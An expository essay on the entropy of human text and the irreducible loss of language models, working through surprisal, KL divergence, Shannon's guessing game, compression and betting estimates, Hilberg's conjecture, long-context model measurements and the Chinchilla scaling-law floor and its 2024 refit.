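# What the entropy of human text implies for imitating human error

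## Entropy, prediction and the lowest possible loss

Language models learn to predict text, piece by piece, from very large collections of human writing. Their predictions keep improving but can never become perfect, because a writer can almost always continue a sentence in more than one way. Even the best possible predictor would be left with some uncertainty, which researchers call the irreducible entropy of the text, and no model's error can fall below it.

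Human writing also contains misspellings, wrong sums, false beliefs and lies. If there is a limit to how well anything can predict text, a predictor at that limit might have to reproduce all these mistakes, since they are part of the text. Or it might be able to ignore them as noise. To tell whether either answer is right, we need to know exactly what the limit measures.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published curves of their models' cross-entropy loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's curve in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that AI companies should use this measure to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) replied twelve days later with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

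### Surprisal and entropy

In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) ask which word is likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Blue, green and clear are good guesses, and refrigerator is a bad one. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that only four words can come next: "blue" with probability 1/2, "clear" with 1/4, "green" with 1/8 and "still" with 1/8.

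The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so "blue" has a surprisal of 1 bit, "clear" 2 bits, and "green" and "still" 3 bits each. Halving the probability adds one bit, and a word with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a word's surprisal is also the smallest number of bits that can encode it so that anyone with the same probabilities can recover it exactly. For a long text, existing coding methods come within a couple of bits of the theoretical total. The recovered text matches the original exactly, including its typing errors, so each error takes up some space in the file.

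Entropy is the average surprisal when the probabilities are the true ones:

H(P) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the pond sentence, this gives ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. Four equally likely words would give 2 bits, the maximum for four candidates.

Most places in a text are easier or harder to predict than this one. After "the water of Walden", the word "Pond" is almost certain. Conditional entropy averages the uncertainty over all such contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. If half the places in a text had an entropy of 0 bits and the other half 1.75 bits, the conditional entropy would be 0.875 bits. Taking more of the context into account can lower this average but cannot raise it.

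The entropy rate is the value that the conditional entropy approaches as the context grows without limit. In the endless text "abababab...", half the letters are a and half are b, so each letter carries 1 bit without context. Knowing the preceding letter removes all the uncertainty, so the entropy rate is zero. In human writing, the useful context reaches much further back. A name that appears in the first chapter is more likely to appear in the tenth, and a writer who has misspelled a word twice will probably misspell it again.

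All of these quantities are properties of a process that could have produced other texts. A finished book is a single fixed sequence of letters, and a single sequence strictly has no entropy rate, as Liu (2024) points out in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, an essay on what the loss of language models means. To estimate one, people have to treat the text as a sample from some source. They usually also assume that the source is ergodic, which means roughly that one very long sample has the same averages as any other.

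### The loss of a predictor

A real predictor has only its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Its cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal, under those probabilities, of the words people actually wrote. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like", and the surprisal of "chocolate" is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The other words are scored the same way, and the loss is the average. If "really" had a probability of 1/16, "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8, the surprisals would be 4, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss 3 bits per word.

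Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices. It is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, as uncertain as a guess among eight equally likely words. Lascarides, in slides for a University of Edinburgh course, gives the example of 6 bits, a perplexity of 64. Pachocki treats loss and perplexity as equivalent because each determines the other. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

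A predictor that is too confident about the pond might give "blue" a probability of 85% and each of the other three words 5%.

| Next word | True probability | Surprisal at the true probability | Predictor's probability | Surprisal at the predictor's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 1/2 | 1 bit | 85% | 0.23 bits |
| clear | 1/4 | 2 bits | 5% | 4.32 bits |
| green | 1/8 | 3 bits | 5% | 4.32 bits |
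| still | 1/8 | 3 bits | 5% | 4.32 bits |
| Average, using the true probabilities | | 1.75 bits | | 2.28 bits |

When the word is "blue", the predictor's loss is lower than it would be with the true probabilities, but in the other half of cases it is much higher. Its average loss is 2.28 bits, compared with an entropy of 1.75 bits. A predictor that gave each word 25% would have a loss of exactly 2 bits, so the overconfident predictor does worse than uniform guessing, even though it correctly gives "blue" the highest probability.

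The excess of 0.53 bits has a name, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To see where it comes from, write p for the true probability of a word and q for the predictor's. For any single word,

−log q = −log p + log(p/q)

Averaging both sides with the true probabilities gives

loss = entropy + divergence, where divergence = Σ p log(p/q)

For the pond, the divergence is ½ log₂(0.5/0.85) + ¼ log₂(0.25/0.05) + 2 × ⅛ log₂(0.125/0.05), or −0.38 + 0.58 + 0.33 = 0.53 bits. The entropy term does not contain q, so a better predictor can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence, which is the gap between the predictor's loss and the lowest possible loss.

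### Why the true probabilities give the lowest loss

It remains to show that the gap is never negative. The proof needs one fact about natural logarithms: ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = q/p. Then, summing over the words that can occur,

Σ p ln(p/q) = −Σ p ln(q/p) ≥ −Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ p − Σ q ≥ 0

The last step holds because the true probabilities add up to 1 and the predictor's add up to at most 1 over the same words. Equality requires q = p for every word, so the loss is lowest if and only if the predictor's probabilities equal the true ones.

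Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews these scores, which were first sought in weather forecasting to keep dishonest forecasters from exploiting the scoring. It also states that when a forecast depends on available information, such as the preceding words of a text, a strictly proper score is best on average only when the forecast equals the true probabilities given that information.

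Some reasonable-looking scores do not favor the true probabilities over all other forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the zero-one score, which rewards a forecast only when its likeliest outcome happens. Under that score, the overconfident predictor and the true probabilities tie in the pond example, because both rank "blue" highest and are right half the time. A reward equal to the probability given to the word that came would be worse, because it encourages exaggeration. The true probabilities would score 0.34 on average, while a forecast of 100% for "blue" would score 0.5. Under log loss, that forecast has an infinite average loss, because the surprisal is infinite half the time. Gneiting and Raftery also cite a 1979 result by the statistician José Bernardo that, under mild conditions, a proper score that depends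 only on the probability given to what happened must be a form of the logarithmic score.

Most mistakes are unlikely continuations, so a score that counted only a model's best guess would not constrain the probabilities the model assigns to them. Log loss does constrain them, because it is lowest only when those probabilities are also right.

The loss only weakly penalizes errors about rare events, though. Suppose a misprint has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 at a certain point and a predictor gives it 1 in 2,000. This twofold error produces a divergence of less than 0.0003 bits. A model can therefore have a loss very near the floor and still make large relative errors about rare events. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The theorem establishes where the minimum lies, but models can fall short of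 it in many ways.

Liu explains the gap through a judge who reads a stream of text, knows the exact probabilities of both the human and the model, and must decide which of them wrote it. If the human wrote it, each piece of text shifts the evidence towards the human by an average equal to the gap. With the gap in natural-logarithm units, the number of pieces needed to reach odds of 10 to 1 is about ln 10 divided by the gap. A gap of 0.1 per piece requires about 23 pieces, and half that gap requires twice as many. If the gap is zero, the evidence never accumulates. Real judges do not know those probabilities and need far more text.

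### Units

Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The unit also specifies the length of text used for averaging, such as a character or a token. Language models work in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and their developers usually report nats per token. Work on the entropy of English more often uses bits per character.

Converting nats per token to bits per character requires an assumption about the average length of a token. Liu ran the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a collection of Wikipedia text and found an average of 4.5 characters per token. At that average, a hypothetical loss of 2 nats per token equals 2 × 1.443 = 2.89 bits per token, or 0.64 bits per character. With a tokenizer that averaged 4 characters per token, the same loss would equal 0.72 bits per character. Losses per token are therefore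 not comparable between models that split text differently. Greene avoids this problem by using bits per byte, where one byte stores an ordinary English character in a computer file.

### Lowest for which text, and given what?

The irreducible loss depends on the kind of text. Greene measured how well Qwen3-14B compresses different material. News articles from 2026 took 0.60 bits per byte, while *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language, took 1.87. These figures are total losses, so they do not show how much of the difference is irreducible. Joyce's prose may be less predictable for anyone, or the model may be further from the best possible prediction of it. Lascarides makes the same point by asking students whether a cross-entropy of 5.2 is good. There is no way to tell, because a low figure can mean a good model or an easy text, so only comparisons on the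 same text are informative.

The lowest possible loss also depends on the information available. Suppose the author of the pond sentence kept a diary that shows whether the next word is "blue". Half the time it is, and no uncertainty is left. The other half of the time, "clear" has a probability of 1/2 and "green" and "still" have 1/4 each, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average with the diary is therefore 0.75 bits, one bit lower than without it. A predictor with the diary and one without it could each give the true probabilities for the information it has, and their average losses would still differ by that bit. Someone who knows the author, the topic or what happened that morning may be able to reduce uncertainty that no one could reduce from the page alone.

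Difficulty of calculation does not add to entropy. Liu gives the example of a string of digits that looks random, as if each digit carried the full log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The string comes from the decimals of π, starting about a hundred places in, so its entropy is zero. Someone who fails to recognise it will see noise, but only because of the limits of their methods. The floor counts only the uncertainty that remains given the available information, however much work it would take to use that information. Nobody can therefore determine the floor from a model's performance alone, so researchers have had to estimate it indirectly from human guessing, compression and models' training curves.

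### Base models, post-training and temperature

The losses that Pachocki and Kaplan published are for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Companies then turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples, feedback and reinforcement learning (training by reward). According to Kaplan, this is where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless, and the pretraining loss does not depend on it. A low loss in the base model therefore does not establish how the finished chatbot handles human errors.

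A model's output is a list of probabilities, so generating text also requires a rule for picking a word from the list. The usual rule is to draw at random, with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the draw uses the model's own probabilities, so a perfect predictor would complete the pond sentence with "blue" half the time and "still" one time in eight. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between probabilities. At 0.5 the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises "blue" to 73% and cuts "still" to under 5%. Near zero the model writes "blue" every time, although half the writers it learned from would have chosen another word.

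## Estimating the entropy of text with people, compressors and language models

A predictor's average loss on text that is new to it is never below the entropy, so any predictor gives an upper bound on the entropy of such text. Researchers have lowered this bound for decades by predicting better. Lower bounds are much harder to find because they have to hold for every possible predictor, including those nobody has built.

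### Guessing letters

Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* reduced English to 27 symbols, the letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely, each would carry about 4.75 bits. Accounting for the frequencies of single letters lowers this to 4.03 bits, pairs to 3.32 and triples to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he turned to people, who know far more about English than the tables contained.

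In Shannon's game, a person guesses the next letter of an unfamiliar passage until they get it right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. In one passage of 102 symbols, the guesser got 79 right on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

These counts contain all the information in the passage. Suppose the guesser has an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list of counts, the twin could rebuild the text by writing down their third guess wherever the list has a 3, and so on. The entropy of the text therefore equals the entropy of the list, which is much simpler because it consists mostly of 1s.

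Let qᵢ be the share of letters that took i guesses. Shannon derived two bounds from these shares:

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Suppose half the places in a text are certain and the other half are like the pond sentence, with four candidates of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 0.875 bits, as before. An ideal guesser, who always names the candidates in order of their true probability, would need one guess 75% of the time, two guesses 12.5%, and three or four guesses 6.25% each. The formulas give a lower bound of 0.63 bits and an upper bound of 1.19 bits.

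The upper bound is too high here because the shares pool all the places and so don't show which ones were easy. The lower bound is the entropy of the most predictable text that could have produced the same shares, in which every place has one or more equally likely letters. In this case 62.5% of places would have one candidate, 12.5% would have two and 25% would have four, with entropies of 0, 1 and 2 bits respectively.

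The upper bound holds for any guesser, but Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal one. Someone who guessed the 27 symbols in random order would produce a "lower bound" of 4.75 bits, far above the real entropy. Shannon knew that his human guessers were not ideal, but he judged from rough calculations that the formula falls below the entropy by more than their mistakes raised the result.

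The main experiment used 100 samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and the guesser could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. When the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the lower and upper bounds on the entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. These figures are still the best-known estimate of the entropy of English, but they rest on very few letters. Shannon proved that the true upper bound can never rise with more context, yet sampling noise makes his measured one rise from 1.7 to 2.1 bits when the context grows from 13 letters to 14.

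Shannon's estimates also describe unusually clean text. He used an edited biography, which has few misspellings, and removed the punctuation and capital letters, where careless writers make many of their errors. His range is therefore weak evidence about the entropy of hastily typed messages.

Later work tried to narrow the range by having a language model play the same game. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* compares the model's known loss with its two bounds and assumes that the human result falls in a similar place between them, which suggests a value below 1.0 or 1.1 bits per character. This is an estimate rather than a bound because people and the model may make different kinds of mistakes.

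### Betting on letters

A guesser who is 99% sure of a letter and one who is 40% sure make the same first guess, so guess counts do not measure confidence. Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, pointed out that Shannon's bounds therefore do not converge on the true entropy even with unlimited text, except for degenerate sources.

They replaced the guesses with bets. The player divides all of their capital among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the right symbol pays 27 for 1. Spreading the capital evenly leaves it unchanged, putting half on the right symbol multiplies it by 13.5, and putting none there loses everything.

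If the player stakes a share b on the letter that comes, the capital is multiplied by 27b. The logarithm of the capital therefore grows by log₂ 27 + log₂ b at each letter, and

log₂ 27 − average growth = average of −log₂ b

The right-hand side is the player's cross-entropy loss, with stakes in place of probabilities, so it is an upper bound on the entropy. Betting in proportion to the true probabilities gives the lowest loss, so it is the most profitable strategy in the long run.

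Cover and King used the Jefferson biography again. Their 12 players averaged 1.34 bits per character, according to *Upper Bound of Entropy Rate Revisited* (Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski, 2016). *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages*, a review by Dębowski (2018), gives 1.25 bits for a committee of the players. At that rate, the committee's capital would have grown about elevenfold with each character. Betting gives no lower bound on the entropy, so it doesn't show how much a better player could have won.

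### A word model

Computers made it possible to replace the human players. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) built a model at IBM that predicted each word from the two words before it, using counts from 583 million words of news, office letters, legal records and novels. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, 500 samples of American prose printed in 1961. The corpus has almost six million characters, while earlier estimates had used a few hundred letters at most.

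The model covered all 95 printable characters, so it had to account for capitals and spacing as well as words. Its loss was 1.75 bits per character. This is an upper bound as long as the model contains no information about the test text. Brown and colleagues applied this condition strictly, since even limiting the alphabet to the characters in the test sample would have lowered the figure and made it invalid as a bound.

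Brown and colleagues also split their total by the parts of the model. Choosing the words took 1.61 bits per character, spelling 0.08, capitals 0.04 and spacing 0.02. The spelling figure is for words outside the model's list of 293,181 spellings, which had to be spelled out character by character, so it is not a measure of misspellings. The most common of these unknown items were codes for formulas and symbols, and others included "Khrushchev" and "skywave". A misspelling that produced another listed word, such as "form" for "from", would have added to the 1.61 bits instead.

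The researchers wrote that their three-word method "seems almost moronic" as linguistics, since it ignores meaning and most grammar. They expected others to beat 1.75 bits, and models have since done so. Greene measured 0.60 bits per byte on news articles from 2026, about a third of the earlier figure. This equals Shannon's lower bound but doesn't contradict it, because Shannon's players had only 100 letters of context and a different kind of text.

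### Compression and extrapolation

A compressor gives an upper bound too, because no method can shrink text below its entropy on average. General-purpose compressors start with no information about English. Takahira and colleagues used a type called PPM, which predicts each character from what followed the same preceding characters earlier in the file. Its predictions are poor at first and improve as it processes more of the file. In theory, compressors of this family eventually reach the entropy rate if the source is ergodic and its statistics do not change over time.

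No file is long enough for that. Takahira and colleagues compressed newspaper collections of up to 7.8 gigabytes, and the rate was still falling at the end. For the largest, from the *New York Times*, it had reached 1.60 bits per character. They therefore measured the rate r at many lengths n and fitted two curves to the results:

r(n) = A nᵝ⁻¹ + h

r(n) = exp(A nᵝ⁻¹ + h′)

As n grows, the first curve levels off at h and the second at exp(h′), and these limits are the estimated entropy rates. For the English newspapers combined, the first curve gave about 1.30 bits per character and the second 1.13. The researchers preferred the lower figure because the second curve fitted better on average. However, the theory of language doesn't establish that either curve is correct, and the choice changes the estimate by 0.17 bits per character.

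The true entropy of a text may be above or below an extrapolated limit. Palada and Malone, in *Entropy Estimates for the Irish Language*, applied the first curve to Irish and English versions of the Bible, the Irish constitution and an EU regulation. For the King James Bible, the fitted limit, which estimates the lowest possible rate, was 1.63 bits per character, higher than the 1.53 their best compressor had already reached.

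The same study shows that compression can overestimate entropy when patterns are hard to find. Palada and Malone compressed a string of a million digits in which each digit records whether an odd number is prime. Like the decimals of π, this string has an entropy rate of zero. The best compressor used 0.60 bits per digit, close to what would be expected if primes occurred at random. If human writing contains regularities that are similarly hard to find, compression will overestimate its entropy too.

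Entropy estimates per character also depend on the script. Takahira and colleagues estimated 3.85 bits per character for Chinese newspapers, over three times the English figure. When they spelled Chinese and Japanese texts in the Latin alphabet, the estimates came close to the English ones.

### Hilberg's conjecture

Shannon thought his bounds were leveling off at around 100 letters of context. In 1990 the electrical engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted the same points on log-log axes and saw a straight line that kept falling. He inferred that the information in a text grows only with the square root of its length. A text four times as long would contain twice as much information, so each character would contribute half as much on average. As the text grew without limit, the entropy rate would fall to zero.

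Longer texts would still contain more information in total, but less and less per character. A predictor given enough of the preceding text would be nearly certain of almost every character.

Dębowski calls this consequence dubious and describes a weaker version of the conjecture, in which the information in k characters is roughly

B kᵝ + h k

The second term keeps the entropy rate at h, which is above zero, while the first makes the approach to h very slow. Takahira and colleagues also thought a rate of zero highly unlikely. A zero rate would have made their data points fall steeply on the scale they used as the files grew, but the points bent slightly upwards at the largest sizes. They could not rule it out, because however large a file is, the points could still fall at larger sizes.

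Typing errors also give reason to doubt the strict conjecture. If a constant share of characters are errors that can't be predicted from the earlier text, they add the same amount of uncertainty to every page, and the entropy rate cannot fall below that amount. Edited books could come closer to zero than unedited messages. But even for books, the weaker version implies that an estimate based on a short context will be too high, possibly by a lot.

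### Language models with long contexts

Language models can test this much further than Shannon could, because they can use thousands of characters of context and assign a probability to every possible next token. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) used four fairly small models: OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a model with 1.7 billion parameters that they trained themselves. The texts included web pages, Wikipedia, BBC news, stories and poetry. At each context length, they measured the models' loss in bits per character, which they call the code length.

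At 100 characters of context, the code lengths for web pages were within Shannon's range. They kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. The fourth, the researchers' own, had far less training data and a shorter maximum context, but showed the same kind of decline.

Models could agree with each other and still be far from the floor, since their designs and training data are similar and they may all miss the same things. The researchers therefore also looked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurred at a given distance and calculated how much information one character gives about the other. The amounts were tiny, but in the web pages they remained measurable at distances of thousands of characters. So the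 text does contain long-range structure, but the counts don't measure how much a perfect predictor could gain from it.

Poetry's code length was much higher and seemed to level off. If the plateau is real, seeing more of a poem would give little further help in predicting the next word. But Scheibner and colleagues warn that differences between genres may come partly from what the models were trained on. They also measured poetry only up to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters.

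With more context, the model gave nearly all the probability to a single continuation at a growing share of tokens, so the remaining uncertainty was increasingly concentrated in the other tokens. The growth in near-certain tokens accounted for about half of the fall in the model's average uncertainty, and a general decrease at the other tokens accounted for the rest.

The continuing decline fits Hilberg's conjecture, but it is much slower than one would expect from the data at short contexts. Another possible explanation is that each text has something like a fixed topic and style, which a model identifies more and more precisely as it reads. The decline would then stop once the model had identified them fully. Scheibner and colleagues calculate that, for the texts without a plateau, the entropy remaining at that point would have to be under half a bit per character.

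### A model of how texts divide

All these methods measure predictability without explaining why text has the entropy it does. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, tried to derive the entropy from how texts divide into parts. A story has a few main episodes, each episode has a few events, and so on down to single words. They represent this structure as a tree and assume that the divisions fall at random.

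The rule has one parameter, K, the most chunks a piece can be split into. It splits a piece by placing K − 1 dividers at random among the tokens, with every arrangement equally likely. Some chunks may be empty. It then splits each chunk the same way, until only single tokens and pieces that failed to divide are left.

With three tokens and K = 2, for example, the single divider has four possible positions. Two are at the ends and leave the piece whole. The other two separate one token from a pair, which then has three possible arrangements. The entropy of the whole tree is ln 4 + ½ ln 3, or 1.94 nats. For long texts, the entropy grows in proportion to the number of tokens, at a rate that depends only on K and is about 2.5 nats per token when K = 4.

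To compare this with real text, Zhong and colleagues took 925 stories that people had posted on Reddit. The language model Llama-3.3-70B had an average loss of 2.56 nats per token on them, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three or four characters per token. The researchers also had a language model repeatedly divide the stories into coherent chunks, down to the level of words. The chunk sizes matched the random trees best when K was 4.

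They then repeated the analysis on three other collections. The best value of K was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for children's stories written by people and 6 for modern poetry. The measured losses rose in the same order and were close to the rates the trees predicted. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the entropy rate rises with the complexity of the text, and suggest that K reflects how many ideas a reader has to keep in mind at once.

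The ordering is plausible, and Scheibner and colleagues also found poetry harder to predict than prose. The match between 2.5 and 2.56 nats is harder to interpret. A tree records only the sizes of the chunks, not the words. If the trees of real stories carried 2.5 nats per token out of a total of at most 2.56, anyone who knew the chunk sizes could work out nearly all the words, which is implausible. Real trees probably have much less entropy than random ones, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

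Zhong and colleagues note that the rate can be sensitive to how the smallest chunks divide, which is the least tested part of their theory. They also note that the theory leaves out word choice, grammar and knowledge of the world, and they do not offer it as a complete breakdown of entropy. The tree rate describes random trees rather than the texts themselves, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy of the texts.

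### How much do human players miss?

Entropy estimates from guessing and betting games depend on how well people predict the text, so poor predictions make it look more random than it is. Comparing the players with language models gives some idea of how large this effect is.

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked 60 people to guess the most likely next token throughout passages of web text. The participants saw the right answer after every guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which is over a thousand times smaller, scored higher than every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, in about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

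Accuracy says nothing about confidence, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 54 people to estimate human perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, the players saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by the small model GPT-2, and stated how likely it was that the first was the real one. If people think the real token y is a certain number of times likelier than each alternative x, these ratios determine its probability:

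h(y) = 1 / Σ h(x)/h(y)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, but the researchers estimated it from a small sample, assuming that all the players had the same probabilities in mind. By this measure, people again did worse than the small models.

The second result is weaker than the first because the method heavily penalizes imprecise answers. The players could choose only from eleven values between 1% and 99%. Suppose a player is certain of the right token and always answers 99%. Taken literally, this gives every wrong token about 1/99 of the right one's probability. Over 50,000 tokens, the wrong ones add up to about 500 times the probability of the right one, which is left with about 0.2%. The actual distortion was smaller because the sample contains few absurd alternatives, and the researchers also tested the models with the same rounding. But people who don't distinguish carefully between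 99% and 99.99% will seem much worse at predicting than they are. The small sample, on the other hand, tends to make the human loss look too low.

The players were also at a disadvantage because they had little experience with tokens, which often split words in odd places. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because these tokens were easier or because the filter also removed rare names, which models know better than people. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise notes that the comparison may partly measure how much general knowledge models can store.

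The work first appeared as a blog post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, which made stronger claims. It described language models as "wildly superhuman" at the task and found that people did worse than even a two-layer toy model. Reviewers asked for the further analysis of tokens and rounding, after which one of the researchers called the original results slightly overstated. According to the published paper, some people might beat small models such as GPT-2 with enough practice, but even the best are very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

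The post also compared its results with Shannon's. His range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character corresponds to a perplexity of about 7 to 60 per token, and the new estimate for people was higher. The rounding and the different text could explain part of the difference. The researchers also suggest that Shannon's players, his wife Mary Shannon and the engineer Barnard Oliver, may have been better, and they may have practiced more.

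People write more coherently than GPT-2 but predict text less well, because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor needs the right probability for every continuation, including those the predictor would never write. Human guessing is therefore a poor guide to the entropy of text. It still gives a valid upper bound, but much of that bound may come from inaccuracies in the player's probabilities.

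### One total for each text

The results so far differ in text, alphabet and amount of context, and only some of them are bounds.

| Source | Text | Result | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | A biography, 27 symbols, 100 letters of context | 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character | An upper bound, and a lower bound proved only for an ideal guesser |
| Cover and King | The same biography | 1.25 to 1.34 bits per character | Upper bound |
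| Brown and colleagues | Mixed prose, 95 characters | 1.75 bits per character | Upper bound |
| Takahira and colleagues | English newspapers | 1.13 or 1.30 bits per character, depending on the curve | Extrapolation, not a bound |
| Scheibner and colleagues | Web pages | Still falling at 10,000 characters of context | Upper bound |
| Zhong and colleagues, measured loss | Stories from Reddit | 2.56 nats per token | Upper bound |
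| Zhong and colleagues, random trees | None | About 2.5 nats per token | Theoretical rate, not a bound |

Each method gives a single average surprisal for a text, as do the constants that researchers fit to the training curves of language models. This average doesn't show what caused the individual surprisals. Ten bits might come from a typing error, an unusual but deliberate adjective or a stranger's name. A careful novelist and a careless typist with a plain style could have the same entropy per character for different reasons.

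In the existing breakdowns, Brown and colleagues split their total by model component, and Scheibner and colleagues split theirs by how certain each token was. Neither separates mistakes from choices, which would require knowing what the writer meant to write. That cannot be determined from the probabilities alone.

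## The floor fitted from the training curves of language models

A language model's loss falls as the model grows and trains on more text, but each further improvement takes a larger increase in model size and text than the last. Researchers fit a curve to this decline and extend it to an infinitely large model with infinite training data. The curve levels off at a constant, called the fitted floor, which many researchers treat as the entropy of text.

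Suppose that three models, each trained on ten times as much text as the one before, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25 nats per token. The improvements are 0.50 and 0.25. If they keep halving, all the later improvements will add up to another 0.25, and the loss will level off at a floor of 2.00. But if the third loss were 2.27, the second improvement would be 0.23 and the same reasoning would give a floor of about 2.07, so a change of 0.02 in one measurement would move the floor by 0.07.

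### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known curve of this kind is the work of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

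where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/Nᵃ is the extra loss of a network of limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E.

The researchers fitted the five constants by minimizing the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses across all the runs, using an error measure that limits the influence of outliers. Because such a search can get stuck on a poor solution, they started it from many combinations of values and kept the best result. The best fit gave E = 1.69 nats per token, with exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. At 4 to 4.5 characters per token, this E is 0.54 to 0.61 bits per character, close to Shannon's lower bound.

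Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. They used their answer to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula is now named after it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the advice about budgets. But E is the same however one divides the budget, so it drops out of that calculation, and the advice can be right even if the estimate of E is wrong.

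### The 2024 refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the data from a chart in the original paper, where each point's position gave the model's size and training compute and its color gave the loss. The color scale had 256 shades, which limited the precision of the recovered losses to about 0.01 nats. Using 240 of the recovered runs, they found E = 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, which puts their estimate about four standard errors above the original value.

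The difference arose because Hoffmann and colleagues mistakenly averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The resulting numbers were so small that their program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the original researchers confirmed this. The team also rounded the exponents in the published formula, which made it fit the data even worse. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

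Applying both sets of unrounded constants to Chinchilla itself shows how the fits divide up its loss:

| Part of the predicted loss, in nats per token | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Limited size (70 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Limited data (1.4 trillion tokens) | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Total, before rounding the parts | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two fits predict total losses for Chinchilla that differ by only 0.05 nats, but their floors differ by 0.12. Chinchilla is 0.23 nats above the floor in the original fit and 0.16 in the refit. Most of the disagreement comes from the data term. This term has a smaller exponent in the original fit, so it shrinks more slowly as data grows. The original fit therefore attributes more of the loss to a shortage of data and treats less of it as irreducible.

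Both floors are also far below any loss the experiments reached. The color scale ran from 2 to 5 nats, so every loss in the recovered data was above 1.82. According to the refit, the size term would fall to 0.01 nats only at about 29 trillion parameters, 1,800 times more than the largest models in the experiment had. The data term would fall that far only at about 350 trillion tokens, or 16 quadrillion with the original constants.

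### Curves that agree on the data and differ beyond it

The standard error of 0.03 measures only how much the estimate would vary between sets of runs. It does not account for the possibility that the formula is wrong or that the search missed the best constants.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) checked the search on four published sets of training runs. The usual method gave a fitting error between 2% and 180% larger than the smallest possible. They then extended all the curves that fit the runs at least as well as the usual one to 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the set, reaching the same loss took 14 to 146 times as much compute on the most pessimistic curve as on the most optimistic one.

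A better search doesn't solve this problem. On artificial data, two curves whose fitting errors were within 1% of the minimum gave estimates of the necessary compute that differed by a factor of 75. The fitted floor is the curve's value at infinite scale, so estimating it requires extrapolating even further.

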